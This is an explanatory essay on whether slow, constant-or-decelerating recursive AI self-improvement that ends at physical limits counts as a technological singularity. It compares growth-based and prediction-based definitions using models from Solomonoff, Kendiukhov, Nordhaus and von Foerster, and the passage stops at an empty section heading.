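# Does slow self-improvement that ends at a physical limit count as a singularity?

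## What the question asks

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, which most writers on the subject expect to result from building machines more intelligent than people. But they disagree about what the word means. Some use it for growth that keeps getting faster, others for a point past which nobody can predict the future, and others for the rise of minds far beyond human ones. AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to the risks of AI, says the term is used inconsistently and that people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) no longer use it much.

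Often the disagreement does no harm, because in the usual scenario a machine becomes superhuman, improves itself very quickly, and leaves humans with no basis for forecasting, all at once. These things need not happen together if the machine improves itself slowly. Suppose each version designs a somewhat better one, and the machine keeps finding improvements for centuries or millennia, stopping only when it reaches the limit that energy, matter, heat and the speed of light set for any computer. By then it is vastly more capable than any human being, but its percentage gain per year never rose, and people had a very long time to see it coming. Does this process, *the slow case* from here on, count as a singularity?

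*Recursive self-improvement* means that a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or builds successors that do, at any speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback loops, applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, and where the gains soon die out. In an *intelligence explosion*, machines able to design better machines leave human intelligence far behind. The expected result is a *superintelligence*, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The slow case involves recursive self-improvement and ends in superintelligence, but whether it is an intelligence explosion depends on whether "explosion" implies speed.

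### How several ideas came to share a word

The word "singularity" is a metaphor with two origins. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for example because its value goes to infinity. In physics, the best-known singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down", as Stephen Hawking put it in a line the Long Now Foundation quotes. Writers tend to associate the word with growth if they have the mathematical sense in mind, and with being unable to predict the future if they have the physical sense in mind.

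People have applied the word "singularity" to technology since at least 1958. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes this passage as the origin of the idea. Good's paper does not use the word "singularity".

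Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*). Most later discussion starts from his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, then brought the idea to general readers in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity by the pace of technological change and the depth of its effect on human life.

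Nearly all of these texts combine speed, unpredictability and superhuman intelligence. Ulam's sentence mentions speed and a break with the past, but not machines that think. Good's argument is about superhuman machines, but he also asked, of the later machines that ultraintelligent ones would design, ["who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"] In his argument, each machine designs a better one, but nothing determines whether the next design takes an afternoon or a century. Only the word "explosion" suggests that it would be fast.

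Vinge's 1993 essay describes the singularity in terms of speed, prediction and superhuman intelligence. He wrote of an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which is a claim about speed, and of "a point where our models must be discarded", which is a claim about prediction. In one passage he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but some pages later he called "the intellectual runaway" its essence. He had little reason to choose between them, because he thought that superhuman intelligence would cause the runaway. He argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much faster and includes the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both expected an unknowable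 future, but Vinge thought the fundamental cause was that technology creates something smarter than people.

Kurzweil emphasized pace, but he said the singularity's most important implication was that technology will match and then vastly exceed the best of human traits. Later authors included both pace and superhuman ability in their definitions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. *The Technological Singularity* (2016), drawing on a survey of the controversy by A. H. Eden, finds superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in all careful accounts. The slow case has superintelligence but no acceleration, and it is hard to point to a discontinuity in it. Vinge's argument also relied on superhuman minds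 speeding up progress, which does not happen in the slow case.

### How growth can be unbounded and still end

In the slow case, "unbounded" describes how the machine improves itself, and the limit comes from the world in which the machine runs. The growth can therefore be called unbounded even though it ends, which might otherwise look like a contradiction.

Self-improvement can be limited by its own shrinking gains or by a physical limit. Suppose a machine starts at level 1 and its successive improvements add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. It will never pass level 2, even with unlimited energy, because its gains shrink too quickly. If the improvements instead add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, and so on, the gains still shrink, but the machine can eventually pass any level, though it needs more than 12,000 improvements to pass level 10. Slow self-improvement that ends at a physical limit resembles this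 second machine, except that the physical limit stops it.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* formalizes the same idea by treating the rate of improvement as a function f of the system's current capability. Capability can grow without limit only if f is above zero at every level, which the paper calls the positivity condition. A process that meets this condition may slow down a great deal, but it never stops by itself.

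The physical limit is then an extra term that is negligible at the start and dominant at the end. Animal populations, for example, grow exponentially while food and space are plentiful, but overcrowding later slows their growth, producing an S-shaped curve. Energy, matter, heat and the speed of light constrain a computer in a similar way. If better software stopped helping, the machine could still acquire more chips and more power, so the slow case ends only when physics prevents further gains from both software and hardware. The improvements last that long by assumption, and whether they would in reality is an open question.

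Fast self-improvement also ends at a physical limit. In some models, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and assumes that the model stops matching reality before that date. So ending at a limit does not by itself distinguish slow self-improvement from fast.

### Three paths to the same limit

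Let I stand for the capability of the system, and suppose that the speed at which it improves depends only on how capable it already is:

dI/dt = c·I^p

The left side is the gain in I per year. The constant c sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly greater capability speeds up improvement. At p = 1, doubling the capability doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and the growth is exponential, like compound interest. With p above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the yearly gain, so percentage growth keeps rising. With p below 1, percentage growth keeps falling, though the yearly gain itself still increases as long as p is above zero. At p = 0, the system adds the same amount every year. In the slow case, p is at most 1, so "slow" means that percentage growth never rises.

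Treating intelligence as one number is a severe simplification. Real systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, and nobody has a unit for saying that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. The choice of scale even affects whether growth looks fast. If a quantity doubles every seven years, its logarithm grows at a constant rate, so a researcher who took the logarithm as the true measure of intelligence would report steady progress from the same machine. Some recent economic models avoid this difficulty by measuring efficiency, meaning how much research labour an AI supplies per unit of computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that these are strictly models of an efficiency explosion. Changing the scale does not change calendar dates, however, so a machine that reaches its limit in the year 2200 does so on any scale.

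In this example, the system starts at I = 1, with c = 0.1 a year and a hard limit of one million. All three versions therefore start out growing at 10 per cent a year and differ only in p. We can find the time a system takes to reach level I by dividing the increase in I into small steps, dividing the size of each step by the speed at that point, and adding up the results. This gives ln(I)/c years for p = 1, and (I^(1−p) − 1) / (c·(1−p)) years for any other p.

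| Growth exponent p | First doubling (1 to 2) | Level after 19 years | Time to reach the limit | Last doubling (500,000 to 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 400 | about 20 years | about 3 days |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.7 | about 138 years | about 7 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 3.8 | about 20,000 years | about 5,900 years |

The systems grow similarly at first. After five years they stand at roughly 1.8, 1.6 and 1.6, and an observer with noisy data might struggle to tell them apart. Later they diverge. The system with p = 1.5 takes 19 years to reach 400, then reaches a million within the following year. If there were no limit, it would reach infinity at exactly 20 years. The system with p = 0.5 is growing at only 0.01% a year by the time it nears a million, and its last doubling takes longer than all of recorded history. It would also keep growing without the limit, eventually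 passing two million and then two billion.

These figures depend on c as well as p. If p stays at 0.5 but c is a thousand times larger, 100 a year instead of 0.1, the system reaches the limit in about 20 years, the same as the accelerating one. Its first doubling takes three days and its last takes 5.9 years, so its doubling times are those of the accelerating system in reverse order. Percentage growth falls throughout, yet the process is over quickly. The slow case in its purest form has both a falling or constant percentage growth rate and a long duration, and different definitions of "singularity" depend on different features.

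All three paths end at level one million, and the level itself doesn't show whether the system took two decades or two hundred centuries to reach it. If a singularity is defined by where a process ends, either all three paths count or none do, but if it is defined by how the process got there, some may count and others may not. Most of the dispute about the slow case is over which definition to use.

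### Slow takeoff is a different idea

AI forecasters use *takeoff speed* to mean the calendar time between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. If level 1 in the example is human-level and level 1,000 is, arbitrarily, superintelligence, takeoff lasts 19 years with p = 1.5, 69 years with p = 1 and about 610 years with p = 0.5. In the variant with the larger c, it lasts about seven months, although growth slows throughout.

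Vinge (*Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. He presented both as answers to how long the transition *through* the singularity would last, so he counted a soft takeoff as a singularity. He did not settle in the talk whether a transition lasting millennia would also count.

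The phrase "slow takeoff" invites a more serious misunderstanding. In some AI forecasting it means continuous growth, without sudden jumps, which may still become extremely fast. AISafety.info gives the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who predicts a slow takeoff but considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". He expects hyperbolic growth, which means p is greater than 1 in the equation above. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. Christiano's slow takeoff is thus much closer to the path that finishes in 20 years than to the one that takes 20,000. In a comment quoted in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he acknowledged that some people use the phrase to mean something stronger, such as "no singularity ever", but he considered that position unusual in his own circle. Arguments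 that a slow takeoff can include a singularity therefore do not by themselves show that the 20,000-year path can.

### Four answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, has sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. LessWrong, a discussion forum, lists them as accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Opinions on the slow case divide slightly differently. Those who think a singularity requires ever-faster growth reject the slow case because its percentage growth never rises. Those who define a singularity as a breakdown of prediction have to ask whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome, and how far ahead. Those who count any large enough change, whatever its pace, can accept the slow case because it ends in minds far beyond human ones. Those who think a limit rules out a singularity reject the slow case because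 of the limit, not the pace, so they also reject the path that takes 20 years.

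## The view that a singularity requires ever-faster growth

The function 1/(10 − t) has a singularity, in the mathematical sense, at t = 10. It equals 1 at t = 9, 10 at t = 9.9 and 100 at t = 9.99, and it has no value at t = 10. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. Money earning compound interest eventually becomes a huge sum, but the sum is finite on every date. People who hold the growth view want the technological singularity to keep some of the mathematical meaning. The strict version of the view applies the word only to a *finite-time singularity*, in which a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a definite date. A looser version requires only that percentage growth keep rising for a long time.

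The strict version has a lot going for it. Anyone with a growth equation can work out whether it diverges, without first deciding what human-level intelligence is or at what point forecasting fails. The answer also survives a switch to a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of 1/(10 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 10. (Some changes of scale do remove the infinity, but only by squeezing every possible level of ability under a ceiling.)

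### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early version of this view. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the speed of this improvement depends on how many computer scientists are working on it. He then extended the model to include machines working as computer scientists.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines of equal ability, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff wrote two equations:

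dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first means that spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. A is about 0.173, because a community of size 1 has to double x every four years.

If c stayed at 1, the result would be ordinary exponential progress. But the purchases raise c, a larger c makes computing cheaper sooner, and cheaper computing makes the next purchases bigger. Combining the two equations gives

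dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is well above 1, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent p is close to 2. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". It comes after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget R by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

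He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, about as many as there were people in the profession, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from that point corresponds to R = 0.1, and his equation then reaches infinity in about 2036. The community grows to ten times its original size after about ten years, to a hundred times about a year after that, and to infinity about six weeks later.

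Solomonoff didn't believe what his equations predicted for the last six weeks. "Infinity is a bit high", he wrote, though he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. He knew that when equations in science predict an infinity, they usually stop being valid before that point. He thought his were most likely to fail in assuming that the cost of computing would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. Even for the hundredfold increase, his equations require computing to become almost 9,000 times cheaper during those 11 years, after a thousandfold fall in the previous forty.

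He also explained why the speed would matter to people. A scientific community a hundred times larger might produce a century's worth of inventions in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers all arriving within a year, though any one of them might take a person years to understand. This is probably the best practical argument for the growth view, because societies have often handled new technology badly even with decades to get used to it, and accelerating growth would give them far less time.

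### Infinite level or infinite speed

Later authors defined a singularity more carefully. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He preferred the strong definition because people disagree about how to compare machines with humans. Intelligence that approaches infinity would exceed any human level chosen for the comparison.

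In Kendiukhov's model, humans do the engineering at first. Their intelligence is fixed, so machine intelligence A grows exponentially. When A catches up with human intelligence, the machine takes over the engineering, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k·A². He illustrates this with processor performance, assuming that it doubles every 18 months and that humans start 100 times ahead. The machine then catches up in about ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite about two years later.

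The figure of 100 is very uncertain, since the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. This matters little, because a tenfold error moves the date by less than five years. The growth exponent matters far more. In the general form of the model, dA/dt is proportional to A^n, where n is the exponent called p in the other formulas, and A becomes infinite in finite time only if n is above 1.

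Kendiukhov also described an intermediate case, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, A. The solution is a double exponential, A = e^(e^(c+kt)). Its percentage growth rises forever, but A is finite on every date. He did not count this as a singularity, so even growth that never stops accelerating may not meet his strong definition.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) allows two kinds of finite-time singularity. In the first, capability goes to infinity. In the second, capability approaches a finite threshold while the speed of improvement goes to infinity. For example, the function 1 − √(1 − t) has only reached 1 at t = 1, but its slope there is infinite. A ceiling on capability doesn't rule out the second kind, but the infinite speed it requires is impossible for a machine built from physical parts.

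For the first kind, they proved a bound on the date. If dI/dt is at least a·I^p with p above 1, capability reaches infinity no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a·(p − 1))

With a starting level of 1, a = 0.1 and p = 1.5, this gives 20 years, which is when the fastest of the three example paths would become infinite if it had no limit. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, there is no such time.

Jafari and colleagues proposed estimating p from records of real systems, by measuring the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1 per cent. This makes the growth view testable in principle, but the result depends on where the scale has its zero. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the measured value is exactly 1. If such a quantity starts at 1 and someone adds ten to every reading, the measured value starts at 11 and falls towards 1, although the growth is the same.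 The framework fixes the zero by convention, so a value above 1 over a short stretch of data would prove little.

### What economists look for

Economists have the advantage of a quantity that people already measure, namely output. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguished two kinds of growth explosion:

- Type I: growth rates increase without bound but are finite at any point in time.
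- Type II: output becomes infinite in finite time.

They thought writers on the singularity had predicted different things. Vinge appeared to expect Type II, while Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045, appeared to expect Type I.

Automating the production of goods can lead to a Type I explosion. If machines can do every task, output equals technology A times capital K, and people can always make more capital. Ignoring depreciation, output then grows at the rate g + s·A, where g is the growth rate of technology and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Suppose technology improves by a steady 2 per cent a year, people save 20 per cent of output, and A starts at 0.1. Output grows by 4 per cent a year at first, about 6 per cent after 35 years, 10 per cent after 70 and 18 per cent after 105, even though technology still improves by 2 per cent a year.

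A Type II explosion can follow from automating research. In the simplest version, dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where φ measures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If φ is above 0, which is the same condition as p above 1, A reaches infinity at time 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting value. If φ is below 0, percentage growth falls as knowledge accumulates. Aghion and colleagues also gave an example in which a Type II explosion occurs before machines can do every task, provided that they can do enough of them and that the tasks substitute for one another fairly easily.

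The same authors acknowledged that if an essential task is hard to improve, it will eventually limit how much the economy can produce, however good machines become at other tasks. They contrasted computers, whose speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 after the Second World War, with power stations, which have made modest efficiency gains and are limited by thermodynamics from making many more.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that such an explosion was coming. He counted a singularity as reached when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year, which doubles the economy in under four years. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, its share of production grows. Because information capital is itself a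 product, it eventually produces mostly more information capital, and growth accelerates. One simulation held labour constant, had technical progress improve capital by 10 per cent a year, and made capital and labour moderately easy to substitute (an elasticity of 1.25, where 1 is the dividing line). Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the production side of the model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

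| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
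| The ratio of capital to output rises ever faster | It has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising, though the share of computers fell recently | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, because official figures miss the gains inside it | No broad speed-up | Negative |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products that were getting cheaper fastest, which would raise overall growth. They had, if anything, shifted slightly the other way across 89 categories of spending since 1929. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

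Nordhaus's negative results are more convincing than his dates. He got "100 years" by assuming that recent trends would continue at the same pace, but if the hypothesis is true, the pace will rise. His own simulated economy looks unremarkable for decades before it takes off. His data also predate the current generation of AI systems. Still, if the explosion had already begun, productivity growth should have been rising, and it wasn't. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones described American growth as stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines improve least, to slow the acceleration.

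### No real process reaches infinity

No physical process ever meets the strict definition, because physical limits stop fast self-improvement as well as slow. Self-improvement that reaches its limit in 20 years fails the test, as does self-improvement that takes 20,000. If a definition is meant to tell real or possible events apart, this one is useless because it excludes all of them.

Kendiukhov accepted that physical limits exist but thought them so high that we can ignore them for now. That is a fair reason to use the model to study the early part of the curve, but growth under those limits still doesn't meet the strict definition, because any finite limit, however high, prevents a divergence. Some people conclude that no kind of singularity is possible. Defenders of the growth view usually say instead that critics have taken the infinity too literally.

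They reply that a divergence in a model marks where the model stops describing the world. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Scientists already treat other equations this way. In the theory of phase transitions, such as a liquid turning to gas, some quantities can go to infinity. No laboratory has measured an infinite quantity, but the material does change at about the predicted temperature. On this reading, Solomonoff's 2036 was a date by which some part of his equations would have to fail, after a period of extraordinary growth, and not a date when there would be infinitely many computer scientists.

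This leads to the relaxed version, in which a singularity requires only sustained acceleration over a long range, whatever ends it. The 20-year path now qualifies, since its growth rate rises from 10 to 10,000 per cent a year before it reaches the limit. Nordhaus argued that such a long range is physically possible. The energy needed for a computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC of the 1940s, and he thought that miniaturization could overcome the physical obstacles to accelerating growth. A reduction of that size can support very long but not endless acceleration.

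The relaxed version is less precise, because its defenders have to decide how long the acceleration must last. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list a permanent increase in the growth rate separately from continuous acceleration. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. A single step like that presumably shouldn't count, but several in a row would look much like acceleration. The choice of scale also becomes a problem again. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so two researchers using different scales could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether its percentage growth was rising.

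### The population equation of 1960

There is a real case on which to try out the reply, because one famous finite-time singularity has already come due. Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They argued that people are unlike most animals because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster in percentage terms. In the notation of Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the equation is

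dN/dt = a₀·N^(1+k)

where N is the number of people and the best-fitting k is about 1. The growth exponent is therefore about 2, as in Solomonoff's model. If k is exactly 1, the solution is

N = C / (t₀ − t)

*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives t₀ as 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Setting C to about 180 billion reproduces the 1960 population of 2.7 billion. On this curve, the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves. With 67 years left in 1960, it was due to double by 1993, again around 2010, and infinitely many more times before the end of 2026.

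Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published soon after von Foerster's paper, reported that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of rapid population growth. The date the equation gave, 13 November 2026, has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

When the population left the curve depends on whether we measure its growth rate or its size. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. So the acceleration ended within a few years of the paper that extrapolated it. The size of the population fell behind much later, because it had been ahead of the curve. Umpleby's website, which collects the follow-up literature, lists a 1987 article titled *World Population: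 Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms found the population still ahead in 1994, whereas the historian Alan MacEachern, also cited by UA.News, dates the start of the lag to around 1993. They probably used different population estimates. The gap soon became obvious. To stay on the curve, the population would have had to reach 18 billion by November 2016 and be growing by 10 per cent a year.

The immediate reason population growth stopped accelerating was that people had fewer children. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. *End of the world in 2026?* says the equation failed because it left out finite resources, which is the standard explanation for animal populations. That explanation is less convincing here because birth rates fell while child mortality was also falling and people were living longer, which is not what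 we would expect in a population running out of food. The acceleration ended well short of any physical limit because people's behaviour changed.

Even the curve's good fit to the past may have covered much less than the two thousand years it seemed to. In an interview for Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says the fit is extraordinarily close from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. On the curve, the population grew only about sixfold between 1600 and 1960, which is fewer than three doublings. The same article reports that the economist Javier Birchenall considers the mathematics sound but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law.

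This partly supports the reply about breakdown. The equation stopped describing the world before it reached infinity, and the regime changed from accelerating to slowing growth. But the predicted date was only the latest this could happen. The change came more than sixty years earlier, and nothing in the equation indicated what would cause it or what would follow. A diverging model fitted to AI progress could fail in the same way, with the acceleration ending quietly long before the predicted year.

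The case is also a problem for the relaxed definition. The human population's percentage growth rate rose for centuries, so either humanity has already been through a singularity, which ended when families became smaller, or three doublings are too few. Most defenders of the growth view would presumably choose the second answer, but they would then need to say how many doublings are enough.

### The verdict on the slow case

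The slow case fails both the strict and relaxed versions of the growth view, whatever number is chosen. It fails the strict version because its growth exponent is at most 1, so neither capability nor the speed of improvement becomes infinite at a finite date. Its percentage growth is constant or falling throughout, so it also lacks the acceleration that the relaxed version requires. It does produce a weak singularity in Kendiukhov's sense, since machines end up more intelligent than people. But he pointed out that growth leading up to that event may be linear or even slower, so the weak definition isn't a version of the growth view.

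The verdict applies to the machine's capability, but the economy around it could behave differently. In the Type I example, output accelerated although technology improved at a steady rate. In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson observed that growth also speeds up in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. A machine that improves at a constant percentage rate could therefore in principle set off an economic explosion, at least until the economy met physical limits of its own. But a fast-growing economy could also supply the machine with more chips and power. If those made it improve at a rising percentage rate, it would no longer be a slow case.

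The earlier example of a system with a thousandfold larger speed constant poses a harder problem for the growth view. That system slows down throughout but still reaches its limit in about 20 years, and the growth view excludes it along with the slow case. Yet Solomonoff's worry about a century of inventions arriving in a single year applies fully to this system, and the worst of the shock would come at the beginning, when people were least prepared. If that worry is the reason for caring about growth, the relevant measure is the amount of change per year, which can be large without acceleration.

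## The view that a singularity is a breakdown of prediction

On the prediction view, a singularity is a point past which people can't usefully forecast, because minds more intelligent than theirs are shaping events. Fast growth might contribute to this failure, but it isn't part of the definition. Vinge liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He never claimed that anything would become infinite, and in 1998 he wrote that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

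### Vinge's argument

The argument of the 1993 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology will produce minds greater than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology.
2. Those minds will then drive events. Vinge thought they would no more be humanity's tools than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.
3. People cannot model the thinking of minds far beyond their own.
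4. Our models of the future assume that people like us make the decisions, so the models fail from that point on.

Vinge supported the first step with the steady progress of computer hardware and the third mostly with analogy. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. He also imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves. Our ideas of good and evil assume separate, stable individuals, so he thought they would fit such minds badly. If so, a forecaster would lack the right concepts as well as the right numbers.

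The fourth step is weaker than it sounds, because giving up a model doesn't mean that nobody can build another. The astrophysicist Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, expects new regularities to appear where an old theory fails. Vinge's argument depends on the third step to establish that humans couldn't learn these regularities either.

He thought science-fiction writers were the first to face the problem, because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. In an earlier remark, quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he advised anyone writing a story set more than a century ahead to put a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible". Presumably the war helps by setting technology back. The advice would be just as good if superhuman minds took the whole century to develop.

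### Whether speed is part of the definition

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the singularity "will probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". The word "probably" suggests that he expected speed but didn't consider it part of the definition. The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity also suggests this, because it attributes the real strangeness to the kind of mind rather than how fast it runs. But he also once called the runaway the essence of the singularity, so the essay alone doesn't settle whether a singularity has to be fast.

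Vinge had to be more precise five years later, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on an email list, which Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The first claim includes a rough date, but neither includes a rate of growth.

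Vinge called a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He expected it because, in his view, adaptation speeds up whenever something finds a faster way to test ideas (quoted in Hanson's *Clarifying Timing Claims*, 1998). Humans can test ideas in imagination several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection can test them on living animals, and computers might be faster still. Hanson objected that economic progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of brains, and that computers had since become much faster without speeding up progress much more.

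In the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, but he also counted a soft takeoff as a way for the singularity to happen, as he did again in 2005. He told another commentator that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Hanson concluded that Vinge's opinions about how soon superhumans would appear and how fast change would follow were "not part of his concept".

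Hanson was probably right about that, but he had quoted Vinge as giving "about a century" for a soft takeoff, and the slow case could last far longer. Still, Vinge also took seriously a very gentle scenario, Metaman, in which human civilization and its machines together become the superhuman entity. He recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought this had happened centuries earlier.

Other participants wanted the definition to include speed. The philosopher Max More thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take decades or even centuries. He said this wouldn't be a singularity, and that he expected "a Surge" instead.

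Prediction can fail even when change is slow. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" where a tiny cause decides between very different results. One of his examples was a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside. If the rock sits at a watershed, an imperceptible push determines which of two valleys it rolls into. Its fall would be no easier to predict if it sat there for a thousand years first.

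### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a core claim and a bolder strong claim. He thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which make forecasting possible. The core claim of the event-horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange. Its strong claim adds that a predictor must be at least as smart as whatever it predicts, a premise LessWrong also includes in its summary of the school. The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school is that smarter minds can build still smarter ones, and its strong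 claim is that this feedback quickly produces superintelligence.

Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can reliably make this forecast, because those machines will decide what happens to chips. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the forecast is also wrong, because progress should speed up once machines do the research. But the two claims conflict, because if the future were completely unpredictable, nobody could know that it would contain an explosion.

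In one version of the slow case, the machine improves at a constant percentage rate. The accelerating-change school extrapolates smooth curves of this kind. If the curve holds, an observer can predict how capable the machine will be in 500 years but might still not know what it will do. The event-horizon school is mainly concerned with what the machine will do, so being able to predict its capability doesn't by itself refute the prediction view.

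### Bostrom's objection

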